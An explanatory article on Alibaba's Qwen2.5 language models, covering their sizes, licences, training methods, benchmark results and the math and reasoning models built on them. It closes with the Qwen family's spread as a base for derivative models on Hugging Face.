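# Qwen2.5: Alibaba's 2024 open-weight language models and what was built on them

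## The September 2024 release: models, licences, training and scores

Qwen2.5 is a family of language models that the Chinese company Alibaba released on 19 September 2024. A language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Its output depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Model names include the number of parameters in billions, so a 7B model has roughly seven billion.

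Developers make a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, they adjust the model's parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but has not been trained to answer requests, so it may follow a question with more questions. In post-training, they train the base model on examples of requests and good answers, among other methods, to produce an instruction-tuned model. Alibaba adds "Instruct" to the names of these models. Anyone who has the parameters can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose, such as answering medical questions or learning a new language. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch.

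Alibaba put Qwen2.5's parameters, or weights, online for anyone to download and run, so outsiders can fine-tune the models. Alibaba Cloud, the group's cloud-computing arm, announced "what might be the largest opensource release in history", but "open-weight" is more exact because the company did not release the training data.

Alibaba had been publishing Qwen models since 2023 and had released Qwen2 in June 2024, three months before Qwen2.5. Qwen's main rival was Llama, Meta's open-weight family. In *Qwen2 Technical Report*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) called Llama 3 the state of the art among open-weight models and conceded that their largest model still trailed it slightly in English, especially in comprehension and coding.

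### Sizes, variants and licences

Alibaba published the models in seven sizes, each with a base and an Instruct version. The figures below come from *Qwen2.5-LLM*, Alibaba Cloud's companion post to the launch announcement.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Longest input (tokens) | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.49 | 32,768 | Apache 2.0 |
| 1.5B | 1.54 | 32,768 | Apache 2.0 |
| 3B | 3.09 | 32,768 | Qwen Research |
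| 7B | 7.61 | 131,072 | Apache 2.0 |
| 14B | 14.7 | 131,072 | Apache 2.0 |
| 32B | 32.5 | 131,072 | Apache 2.0 |
| 72B | 72.7 | 131,072 | Qwen |

The 3B, 14B and 32B models had no counterpart in Qwen2. Alibaba Cloud added them because users had asked for models of 10 to 30 billion parameters for commercial products and models of about 3 billion for phones. It also released two specialised lines, Qwen2.5-Coder for programming and Qwen2.5-Math for mathematics.

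The company's count of "over 100 models" includes far fewer than 100 separately trained language models. Alibaba Group's *Alibaba Cloud Unveils Qwen2.5, Full-Stack AI Infrastructure Enhancements at 2024 Apsara Conference* (2024) also counted audio and vision models, and quantised copies at several levels of precision. A quantised copy stores each parameter in fewer bits, so it fits into less memory but loses some accuracy. The 3B Instruct model occupies 5.8 GB at 16 bits per parameter, according to the file list in Hippius' *Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct*, a copy of the model's page. The version in Ollama's *qwen2.5:3b*, packaged for people who run models on their own computers, stores most parameters in about 4 bits and occupies 1.9 GB.

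Five of the seven sizes carry the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the material as long as they keep the notices. The 3B's research licence allows only research or evaluation, and a business must ask Alibaba Cloud for separate permission. The 72B is free for commercial use unless a company's product has more than 100 million monthly active users, in which case Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement* (2024) requires the company to request a licence.

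Under both special licences, anyone who uses the Qwen model or its outputs to train another model and then distributes that model must also display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in the documentation. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user called Nekuromento pointed out that the group MadeAgents had mistakenly published a model made from the 3B under a licence that permits commercial use. The group corrected the licence.

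Two other Qwen2.5 models, Turbo and Plus, were never open, and customers could use them only through Alibaba's paid service. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, while the open models are all dense, which means they use every parameter for every token. The launch publicity's comparison with the best American models of the day was for Plus, not the open models. Alibaba Cloud admitted that Plus was behind OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet "in some aspects".

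### Pre-training

The most visible change from Qwen2 was the amount of pre-training text. Alibaba used up to 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5, compared with 7 trillion for Qwen2 and 3 trillion for Qwen1.5. It was not obvious that the extra text would help. While preparing Qwen2, Yang and colleagues had relaxed their quality threshold to obtain 12 trillion tokens, but a model trained on this larger set did not perform significantly better than one trained on the stricter 7 trillion, and they suspected that volume alone does not necessarily improve a model.

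For Qwen2.5 the team therefore also worked on the quality and mix of the text, using older Qwen models for much of this work. Instruction-tuned Qwen2 models rated documents, and the team dropped those that rated poorly. Qwen2 models also wrote new training text, particularly in mathematics, code and factual subjects, which the team filtered with scoring models. Finally, Qwen2 models sorted the material by subject. The sorting showed that online shopping, social media and entertainment took up too much of the web text, often as repetitive templates, while science, technology and academic writing were scarce. The team cut back the first group and gave more weight to the second.

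The last step was to lengthen the context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Training on long texts takes a lot of computation, so the team did most of it on sequences of 4,096 tokens and moved to 32,768 only at the end. The models encode a token's position as a set of rotations. The team slowed these rotations by raising a constant called the base frequency from 10,000 to 1,000,000, which keeps distant positions distinguishable. For the 7B and larger models, two techniques extend the limit fourfold, to 131,072 tokens, when the model is in use. YARN rescales the model's attention (the mechanism that relates tokens to one another), and dual chunk attention divides a long text into pieces of manageable length. Yang and colleagues had found that the two techniques together raised the 72B Qwen2 model's score from 73 to 90 on a test of finding several facts scattered through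 128,000 tokens.

The team changed the quantity, filtering and subject mix of the training data together, so comparing the two generations cannot show which change was responsible for the improvement. Between the base models Qwen2-72B and Qwen2.5-72B, the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 50.9 to 62.1, and the score on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, rose from 76.9 to 84.7. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose less, from 84.2 to 86.1. The score on HumanEval, another Python test, fell from 64.6 to 59.1.

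### Post-training

The team turned the base models into Instruct models in three steps.

In supervised fine-tuning, Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on more than 1 million examples of a request paired with a good answer. Many of these targeted tasks that Qwen2 did poorly, such as writing long answers (Qwen2.5 can write more than 8,000 tokens, up from about 1,000), working with tables, and producing output in strict formats that other programs can read.

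Next came direct preference optimisation, or DPO, on about 150,000 pairs of answers. Each pair consists of two answers to the same request, one better than the other. The team let the model answer new requests and checked the results, for instance by running the code it had written; answers that passed became the preferred half of a pair and answers that failed became the rejected half. Training then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. To keep the model from drifting too far, DPO measures both changes against a frozen copy. For a request $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, the quantity to minimise is

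$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from the frozen copy, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the frozen copy holds the model back. The team can prepare all the pairs in advance, which makes DPO cheap and stable, but the model learns nothing from answers it gives while training is under way.

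The third step fills that gap with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. The team used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek had introduced earlier in 2024. The model wrote 8 answers to each request, and a separate reward model, trained on judgements of qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, scored them. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.

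Suppose two of the eight answers score 1 and the other six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each good answer gets a value of about +1.73 and each bad one about −0.58. Training then makes the good answers more likely and the bad ones less likely. Older methods needed a second large network to estimate the expected score, but GRPO uses the group average instead. If all eight answers are equally good, each gets a value of zero and the model learns nothing from them, so the team gave priority to requests on which the scores varied most.

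Post-training probably accounts for much of the improvement from Qwen2's Instruct models to Qwen2.5's, though the better base models contributed too. On Arena-Hard, which uses a language model to judge answers to difficult user requests, the 72B Instruct model's score rose from 48.1 in Qwen2 to 81.2 in Qwen2.5.

### Qwen2.5-Coder

The team built the programming models on the Qwen2.5 design and continued pre-training on 5.5 trillion more tokens. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang et al., 2024) describes the data in more detail than Alibaba has given for the general models. The data included public code in 92 programming languages from repositories created before February 2024, web pages that mix code with explanation, and code generated by an older Qwen model, which the team kept only if it ran. The models trained first on 5.2 trillion tokens of single files, then on about 300 billion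 tokens of whole projects to learn how files depend on each other. The team trained them both to predict the next token and to fill a gap in the middle of a file, which programmers want from autocompletion.

The final mixture was 70% code, 20% ordinary text and 10% mathematics. Hui and colleagues chose it after training the 7B model on three mixtures, and wrote that it outperformed even those with more code. In their results, this is true only of the average over all tests, where the chosen mixture scored 55.0 and pure code 31.3. Pure code did slightly better on the coding tests, scoring 49.8 to 48.3 on the common ones and 40.3 to 38.3 on the harder BigCodeBench. Including text and mathematics kept the model capable of tasks other than programming.

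Only the 1.5B and 7B Coder models were ready at the September launch. Hui and colleagues described the 32B, which followed later in the autumn, as matching GPT-4o in coding, and this holds on most of their code-writing tests. Coder-32B-Instruct scored 92.7 on HumanEval against 92.1 for GPT-4o, and 90.2 on MBPP against 86.8. It scored slightly lower than GPT-4o on the full BigCodeBench, 49.6 to 50.1, and more clearly lower on LiveCodeBench, 31.4 to 34.6. The LiveCodeBench result deserves some weight because the benchmark collects fresh problems from programming contests and the team used only those from July to September 2024, whereas HumanEval and MBPP were years old and freely available online. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model (one trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers), scored 60.0 on the same contest problems, well above both models.

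Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the main innovation was just more data. In a passage on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Clark added the 18 trillion tokens of general training to the 5.5 trillion of code and compared the total, 23.5 trillion, with about 15 trillion for Llama 3. He believed this was the most tokens any developer had disclosed for a single model.

### Keeping test questions out of the training data

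Training data with so much web text is bound to contain some test questions, a problem researchers call contamination. A model trained on the questions or their answers can score well without having the skill the test is meant to measure.

The Qwen2.5 team removed suspect texts with a rule it had devised for Qwen2. The rule depends on the longest common subsequence of two texts, meaning the longest series of tokens that occurs in both in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. A training text goes if this series is at least 13 tokens long and also at least 0.6 times the length of the shorter text. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, with $s_t$ for the training text and $s_e$ for the test item, the team removes $s_t$ when

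$$|\text{LCS}(s_t, s_e)| \geq 13 \quad\text{and}\quad |\text{LCS}(s_t, s_e)| \geq 0.6 \times \min(|s_t|, |s_e|)$$

For a 40-token test question and a longer web page, the threshold is 0.6 × 40 = 24 tokens, because the question is the shorter text. The filter removes the page if it shares at least 24 tokens with the question in the same order. It keeps a page with a reworded version of the question that matches only 20 tokens, even though the page may give the same problem and its solution. It also keeps a translation, which may share almost no tokens with the original.

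The second condition is needed because unrelated texts often share 13 tokens of a stock phrase, a common equation or routine code. When Yang and colleagues looked for test items that shared 13 consecutive tokens with Qwen2's training data, they flagged 75% of HumanEval and 32% of MATH. They judged most of these to be false alarms, and the 72B model's scores did not fall when they left the flagged items out; on MATH the score rose from 69.0 to 74.6. This is fair evidence that verbatim overlap did not inflate Qwen2's results. It is weak evidence about reworded questions, which neither criterion detects. The check also did not cover Qwen2.5, for which other researchers later reported signs of contamination.

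For the Coder models, the team used a simpler filter that removed any training text sharing ten consecutive words with a test item. This filter is stricter on copied passages, but it misses passages in which one word in every ten has been changed.

### Launch scores and independent rankings

Alibaba mainly compared Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, Meta's largest open-weight model, which has more than five times as many parameters. These are the scores Alibaba Cloud published, starting with those where Qwen scored higher.

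| Test | What it contains | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition mathematics | 83.1 | 73.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming contests, May 2023 to September 2024 | 55.5 | 41.6 |
| Arena-Hard | difficult user requests | 81.2 | 69.3 |
| AlignBench | requests in Chinese (out of 10) | 8.16 | 5.95 |
| MBPP | short Python tasks | 88.2 | 84.5 |
| MultiPL-E | tasks in several programming languages | 75.1 | 73.5 |
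| MMLU-redux | exam questions, with errors corrected | 86.8 | 86.2 |
| MT-Bench | conversations (out of 10) | 9.35 | 9.08 |
| MMLU-Pro | harder exam questions | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 49.0 | 51.1 |
| HumanEval | Python functions | 86.6 | 89.0 |
| IFEval | explicit instructions on form | 84.1 | 86.0 |
| GSM8K | school word problems | 95.8 | 96.8 |
| LiveBench | regularly renewed mixed questions | 52.3 | 53.2 |

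The Qwen model beat the larger model on eight of the fourteen tests and lost on six, and its wins were by wider margins. They came mainly in mathematics, contest programming and chat. The chat tests (Arena-Hard, AlignBench and MT-Bench) use a language model as judge, which makes them weaker evidence than tests with fixed answers. The losses include the two hardest tests of knowledge, where a model with more parameters has more room to store facts. The Qwen model won all fourteen tests against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is similar in size.

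The smaller models may have been more useful to developers. In the same set of results, the 32B Instruct model matched the 72B on MATH, at 83.1, and scored slightly higher on GPQA, at 49.5. It was less than half the size and had the freer Apache licence. The 7B scored 75.5 on MATH against 51.9 for Llama-3.1-8B, although the Llama model was better at following instructions about the form of its answers, 75.9 to 71.2.

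All these numbers come from Alibaba. Epoch AI, a research group that combines results from many tests into a single capabilities index, provides an outside assessment on its page *Qwen2.5-72B*. The model scores 127 on the index, up from 122 for Qwen2-72B and level with two closed models, one from OpenAI in August 2024 and one from Google in September 2024. On release it ranked 6th of the 75 models the group tracked. The group's figures also support the model's strength in mathematics. On the hardest level of MATH, it got 63% right, compared with 62% for the Google model and 53% for the OpenAI model.

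By 4 December 2026, the same score of 127 ranked it 173rd of 248 models, tied with three others, and the best model scored 173. On GPQA Diamond, a selection of the hardest science questions, Qwen2.5-72B answers 49% correctly and the best model 97%. The gap is widest for long tasks. Epoch AI lists a "time horizon" for each model, which is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes about half the time. Qwen2.5-72B's time horizon is 5 minutes and 10 seconds, and the leading model's is 17 hours and 25 minutes.

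## September 2024 to March 2025: Qwen2.5-Math, QwQ and the DeepSeek-R1 distillations

The Instruct models of September 2024 could show some working before they answered. Over the next six months, Alibaba and then DeepSeek trained models built on Qwen2.5 to write much longer working, check it, and try another approach when one failed. Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba released in 1.5B, 7B and 72B sizes, already used many of the same methods.

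### Qwen2.5-Math

The team continued pre-training the Qwen2.5 base models on more than 1 trillion tokens of mathematical text. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how they collected it. They trained a small classifier to recognise mathematical writing, used it to search a large crawl of the web, and removed near-duplicates. A 0.5B Qwen2 model then rated the text for quality, and larger Qwen2 models extracted questions and answers from it and wrote new ones. The resulting 72B base model scored 66.8 on MATH, compared with 62.1 for the general Qwen2.5-72B.

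For supervised fine-tuning, the team needed worked solutions to about 1.1 million problems. It took them from its own models, in a loop:

1. The best current model writes several solutions to each problem.
2. If the problem has a known answer, the team discards solutions that end in a different one. If a model invented the problem and nobody knows the answer, a weighted vote among the solutions decides which answer to treat as correct.
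3. A reward model scores the remaining solutions, and the team keeps the best.
4. The team fine-tunes the model on these solutions, uses the improved model to train a better reward model, and starts again.

The final set contained 2 million solutions in English and 500,000 in Chinese.

The reward model learned from 618,000 problems with six solutions each. The team marked a solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. If $k$ of the six are right, there are $k(6-k)$ ways to pair a right solution $y^+$ with a wrong one $y^-$, and training minimises

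$$-\frac{1}{k(6-k)}\sum_{(y^+,\,y^-)}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score for solution $y$ to problem $x$. This pushes the scores of right solutions above those of wrong ones. The team hoped that the reward model would also judge the intermediate steps, but a solution that reached the right answer through a mistake still counted as right in its training data.

The last stage was RL with GRPO, the method that compares each answer with others to the same problem. The team first had its fine-tuned models attempt each problem eight times and kept the 66,000 problems with two to five correct attempts, since the others were too hard or too easy to teach much. During training the model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. A program checked the final answer, setting $v$ to 1 if it was correct and 0 if not. A score that a program can check in this way is a verifiable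 reward. The team combined it with the reward model's score $m$:

$$r = \sigma(0.5\,m) + (v-1)$$

Because $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1, a correct solution always gets a positive reward and a wrong one a negative reward. A wrong solution with a high reward-model score of $m=2$ gets 0.73 − 1 = −0.27, while a correct one with a low score of $m=-2$ gets 0.27. The reward model can therefore affect the ranking among correct solutions or among wrong ones, but it cannot rank a wrong solution above a correct one.

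Qwen2.5-Math can solve a problem by writing out the steps in words and formulas, or by writing Python code for the calculations, which an interpreter runs before the model continues from the result. Using code helps when the model reasons correctly but makes arithmetic mistakes. The table gives single-attempt scores for the Instruct models. OlympiadBench contains olympiad-level problems, and AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number.

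| Model | MATH, steps | MATH, Python | OlympiadBench, steps | OlympiadBench, Python | AIME 2024, steps | AIME 2024, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 75.8 | 79.9 | 38.1 | 49.2 | 3 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| 7B | 83.6 | 85.2 | 41.6 | 55.6 | 5 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| 72B | 85.9 | 88.1 | 49.0 | 60.6 | 9 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

The 7B math model did about as well on MATH as the general 72B Instruct model, which had scored 83.1. Using Python helped most on the olympiad problems. It made almost no difference to the 72B math model on Chinese university entrance questions, where the model scored 68.6 without Python and 68.5 with it.

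The AIME results also show that the 7B model could often reach the right answer but did not do so reliably. With Python, it solved 6 of the 30 problems in one attempt. When it made 64 attempts at each problem and the reward model picked one, it solved 21.

Yang and colleagues filtered their data with the same overlap rule as the general models, and found that MATH's official training set contains near-copies of its test questions. One training problem is to find the remainder when 1 + 2 + … + 10 is divided by 8, and in a test problem the same sum is divided by 9. They removed these near-copies from the training data.

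### QwQ-32B-Preview

In late November 2024, Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, an experimental reasoning model, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Willison (2024) described it as clearly inspired by o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had introduced in September. The Decoder's *Alibaba's QwQ model takes on OpenAI o1 with enhanced reasoning capabilities* gives QwQ's size as 32.5 billion parameters, the same as Qwen2.5-32B.

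Alibaba disclosed very little about the training. The Qwen team's announcement, *QwQ: Reflect Deeply on the Boundaries of the Unknown*, mentions research on reward models that score individual steps, on models that criticise answers, and on RL with feedback from a system, but does not say which of these the team used for QwQ. It does give four scores:

- 50.0% on AIME.
- 90.6% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH.
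- 65.2% on GPQA, graduate-level science questions written so that a web search does not easily answer them.
- 50.0% on LiveCodeBench, the programming-contest benchmark.

The AIME score was a large advance on Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which had solved 9 of 30 problems without Python. The GPQA score is less certain. DeepSeek later reported the same AIME and MATH-500 scores for QwQ-32B-Preview as Alibaba had, but only 54.5% on GPQA Diamond, the subset of the hardest questions. Alibaba did not specify a subset in its post, so the two companies may have used different questions. If the lower score is the fair comparison, the gain over Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had scored 49.5%, was about 5 points rather than 16.

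Alibaba said that QwQ could switch languages in the middle of an answer, or reason in circles without reaching a conclusion. It also said the model needed stronger safety measures and was weaker at common sense and understanding nuance in language than at mathematics and code.

One example in the announcement shows both the benefit of long reasoning and the tendency to go in circles. The task is to make 1 + 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 + 8 × 9 equal 479 by adding one pair of brackets. QwQ's first two attempts are wrong, but it keeps trying positions and calculating the results. It tests the same wrong position three times, getting 275 each time, and considers whether brackets could create a subtraction. Eventually it finds 1 + 2 × (3 + 4 × 5 + 6) × 7 + 8 × 9, checks the sum and gives the correct answer.

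### The DeepSeek-R1 distillations

DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first showed that RL with verifiable rewards could produce long reasoning without worked examples to imitate. Their trial model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1 they added fine-tuning on readable examples and further rounds of RL.

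DeepSeek also used R1's training data to improve much smaller models through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. The data consisted of 804,745 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems, for which an intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions each. The team discarded solutions that were wrong or hard to read, such as those that mixed languages. The other 200,000 examples covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and came largely from the data for DeepSeek's earlier model V3. Almost half of all examples were mathematics and about a quarter were code.

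DeepSeek's fine-tuning examples averaged 5,355 tokens and totaled about 4.3 billion, roughly one four-thousandth of Qwen2.5's pre-training text. The mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens, longer than the 4,096-token maximum Alibaba had used when fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math. DeepSeek raised the limit to 32,768 tokens and made two or three passes through the data.

It distilled into four Qwen base models and two Llama models. The two smallest Qwen models came from the mathematics line and the two larger ones from the general line. There was no RL stage. Guo and colleagues expected that RL would improve the models substantially, but they wanted to demonstrate distillation and left that step to other researchers. These were the scores in January 2025, in per cent:

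| Model | Starting point | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1-Distill 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1-Distill 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| R1-Distill 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | – | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
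| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| o1-mini | – | 63.6 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The 7B result is the best indication of what the new data added, because Alibaba had built its own Instruct model on the same base. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved 5 of the 30 AIME problems (17%) after Alibaba's fine-tuning and RL. DeepSeek's version averaged 55.5% over 64 attempts at each problem after fine-tuning alone. The scoring methods differ, but not enough to explain the gap. The base model evidently had much of the necessary mathematics already, and training on the long examples enabled it to use more of it.

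The 1.5B model outperformed the best closed models, which Guo and colleagues found remarkable, but only in mathematics and only against models that do not reason at length. It scored about half as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on science questions and less than half as much on programming. The 32B model is a stronger example, since it beat o1-mini on all four tests, although o1-mini had a higher rating on problems from the contest site Codeforces, 1820 to 1691.

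Qwen was a good starting point for distillation, but Llama gave similar results. The distilled 32B Qwen model scored slightly higher than the 70B Llama model on AIME (72.6 to 70.0) but lower on GPQA Diamond (62.1 to 65.2). The 7B Qwen model, which had the advantage of Alibaba's extra training on a trillion tokens of mathematics, scored higher than the 8B Llama model on AIME (55.5 to 50.4) but lower on LiveCodeBench (37.6 to 39.6).

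### Distillation compared with direct reinforcement learning

After RL had worked so well for R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues tried applying it directly to a small model, the Qwen2.5-32B base, instead of training that model on a teacher's outputs. They ran RL on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. At each step the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of over 5 million answers. They called the result Qwen2.5-32B-Zero and compared it with the distilled model from the same base and with QwQ-32B-Preview.

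| Test | QwQ-32B-Preview | Qwen2.5-32B-Zero (RL only) | R1-Distill 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, average attempt | 50.0 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0 | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 | 90.6 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 54.5 | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 41.9 | 40.2 | 57.2 |

With RL alone, the base model matched the reasoning model Alibaba had released two months earlier. Distillation did better on every test, by more than 25 points on AIME. Guo and colleagues concluded that distillation is the more economical way to improve a small model, and that RL at this scale needs enormous computing power and may still not match distillation. They added that going beyond human intelligence may require more powerful base models and larger-scale RL.

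The result is good evidence for a developer who can already get R1's outputs. It is weaker evidence about the total compute required, because somebody has to train the teacher first. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, R1 and the fine-tuning data took 147,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), in addition to the pre-training of the 671B base model. The experiment also does not establish a limit on what RL can do for a 32B model. It tested one training recipe, which started from a raw base model with no examples of reasoning, and it did not test distillation followed by RL.

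Qwen2.5 may also have already learned this style of reasoning from text that o1 or similar models had written. To rule this out, Guo and colleagues repeated the RL experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 existed. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's Instruct version, and 18.1% against 4.6% on the 2025 contest, which took place after Qwen2-Math's release. So RL can develop longer reasoning in a Qwen model that could not have been trained on o1's outputs. But in early trials with another 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model, DeepSeek saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. Qwen2-Math's 700 billion tokens of mathematical pre-training may explain the difference, but DeepSeek did not test this.

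### QwQ-32B

On 6 March 2025, Alibaba announced its next model, QwQ-32B, which was built on Qwen2.5-32B and again released under the Apache 2.0 licence (Alibaba, 2025). It showed that RL could improve a 32B model much more than it had in DeepSeek's experiment.

This time the Qwen team outlined the training, in *QwQ-32B: Embracing the Power of Reinforcement Learning*. Training began from a "cold-start checkpoint", a model that had already undergone some fine-tuning. The first RL stage covered only mathematics and programming. A checker compared the model's final answer to each mathematics problem with the correct one, and a server ran its code against a set of tests. Unlike in Qwen2.5-Math, the team used no conventional reward model at this stage. It reported that scores in both subjects kept rising throughout training. A second stage added a general reward model and rule-based checks to make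 the model better at following instructions, giving answers people prefer, and using tools.

Alibaba compared QwQ-32B with R1, o1-mini and two of the R1 distillations on five benchmarks, covering mathematics, programming, mixed questions, following instructions and tool use. According to TechTalks' *Alibaba's QwQ-32B reasoning model matches DeepSeek-R1, outperforms OpenAI o1-mini* (2025), it nearly matched R1 in mathematics and code and beat o1-mini and the distillations. It was behind o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3, which Alibaba's chart left out. It was therefore close to the best open-weight model of March 2025 but not to the best models overall.

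QwQ-32B needs much less memory than R1 but a similar amount of computation per token. R1 has about 20 times as many parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, while QwQ-32B is a dense model and uses all 32.5 billion of its parameters. Its smaller size lets it run on much cheaper hardware. Willison (2025) listed compressed versions of 17.2 to 34.8 GB, small enough for a well-equipped personal computer.

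QwQ-32B started from the same base model as R1-Distill 32B and outperformed it. This weakens, but does not refute, DeepSeek's suggestion that RL on a small model may not match distillation. Alibaba has not revealed what data it used for fine-tuning before RL, and *Compact Reasoning*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data as undisclosed. If the fine-tuning data came from a stronger reasoning model, QwQ-32B would be a case of distillation followed by RL.

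Some of the Preview's faults also remained. Qwen's model page, *QwQ-32B*, recommends adding some randomness to the choice of each token, because always taking the most probable one can lead to endless repetition. Penalising repeated tokens also helps, but a high penalty can make the model mix languages.

Alibaba replaced the QwQ line with Qwen3, whose models can answer either directly or after long reasoning. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) presents this design as simpler and cheaper than deploying two models. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how Alibaba trained the smaller Qwen3 models largely by distillation from the flagship models.

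## 2025 and 2026: the most common base for other models, and the effect on research

DeepSeek was one of many developers that built on Qwen2.5 instead of training a model from scratch. By early 2026, developers were making more new models from Qwen than from all other leading open-weight families combined. That comparison covers every generation of Qwen, and Qwen2.5's share is harder to establish.

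### Counting derivatives

A developer who uploads a model to Hugging Face can add a tag naming the model it came from. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) used these tags to find out which models others build on. They tracked about 1,500 language models from the main developers, and counted a derivative only if it was tagged as based on one of these and had more than five downloads. They left out copies that only repackage a model for use on a personal computer.

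By this rule, Qwen's share of each month's new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Lambert and Brand call the release of Qwen2.5 "a pivotal moment" in this change.

Exactly when Qwen took the lead is uncertain. Lambert and Brand put it as early as June 2024, before Qwen2.5 existed, but they attribute most of that month's jump to spam that their filter missed. Meta then reached its record lead in the second half of 2024. Qwen's position is clearer from May 2025, after which its share stayed at 40% or more.

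Hugging Face's own count is larger. In August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, compared with 82,506 for Google's models, according to Constellation Research, and developers were adding 180 to 210 a day. By Hugging Face's report of 30 November the total had passed 170,000, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. These figures also cover the whole Qwen family. A derivative published in 2026 may come from Qwen2.5, Qwen3 or Qwen3.5, and Lambert and Brand do not separate derivatives by generation.

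Alibaba claims far more, over 300,000. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* pointed out that this was about twice Hugging Face's count at the time. Alibaba runs a model-sharing site, ModelScope, which might account for some of the difference. Hugging Face may also undercount Qwen's derivatives, because someone who starts from Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model may name Unsloth as the source. Unsloth, an account that publishes compressed and ready-to-train copies of other developers' models, is the third-largest source of derivatives.

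### Downloads of the individual models

Download counts do differ between the generations. These are Lambert and Brand's lifetime counts for the Qwen2.5 Instruct models as of 23 May 2026, in millions, alongside those for the Instruct version of the nearest Llama model.

| Qwen2.5 model | Downloads | Nearest Llama model | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 42.9 | – | – |
| 1.5B | 175.0 | Llama-3.2-1B | 68.6 |
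| 3B | 89.4 | Llama-3.2-3B | 42.0 |
| 7B | 133.8 | Llama-3.1-8B | 152.4 |
| 14B | 37.6 | – | – |
| 32B | 22.2 | – | – |
| 72B | 6.7 | Llama-3.1-70B | 21.6 |

The four smallest models account for 87% of the Qwen total. Qwen2.5 was well ahead of Llama at 3B and below, but behind it at 7B to 8B and at about 70B. The 32B Instruct model had also fallen behind a related model, DeepSeek's 32B distillation, which had 24.7 million downloads.

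Download counts are an imprecise measure of how many people use a model. Hugging Face records a download whenever a program requests a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds a year. But a company can also download a model once and serve millions of customers from the stored copy. Lambert and Brand think the broad trends hold despite these errors because other measures of use show them too.

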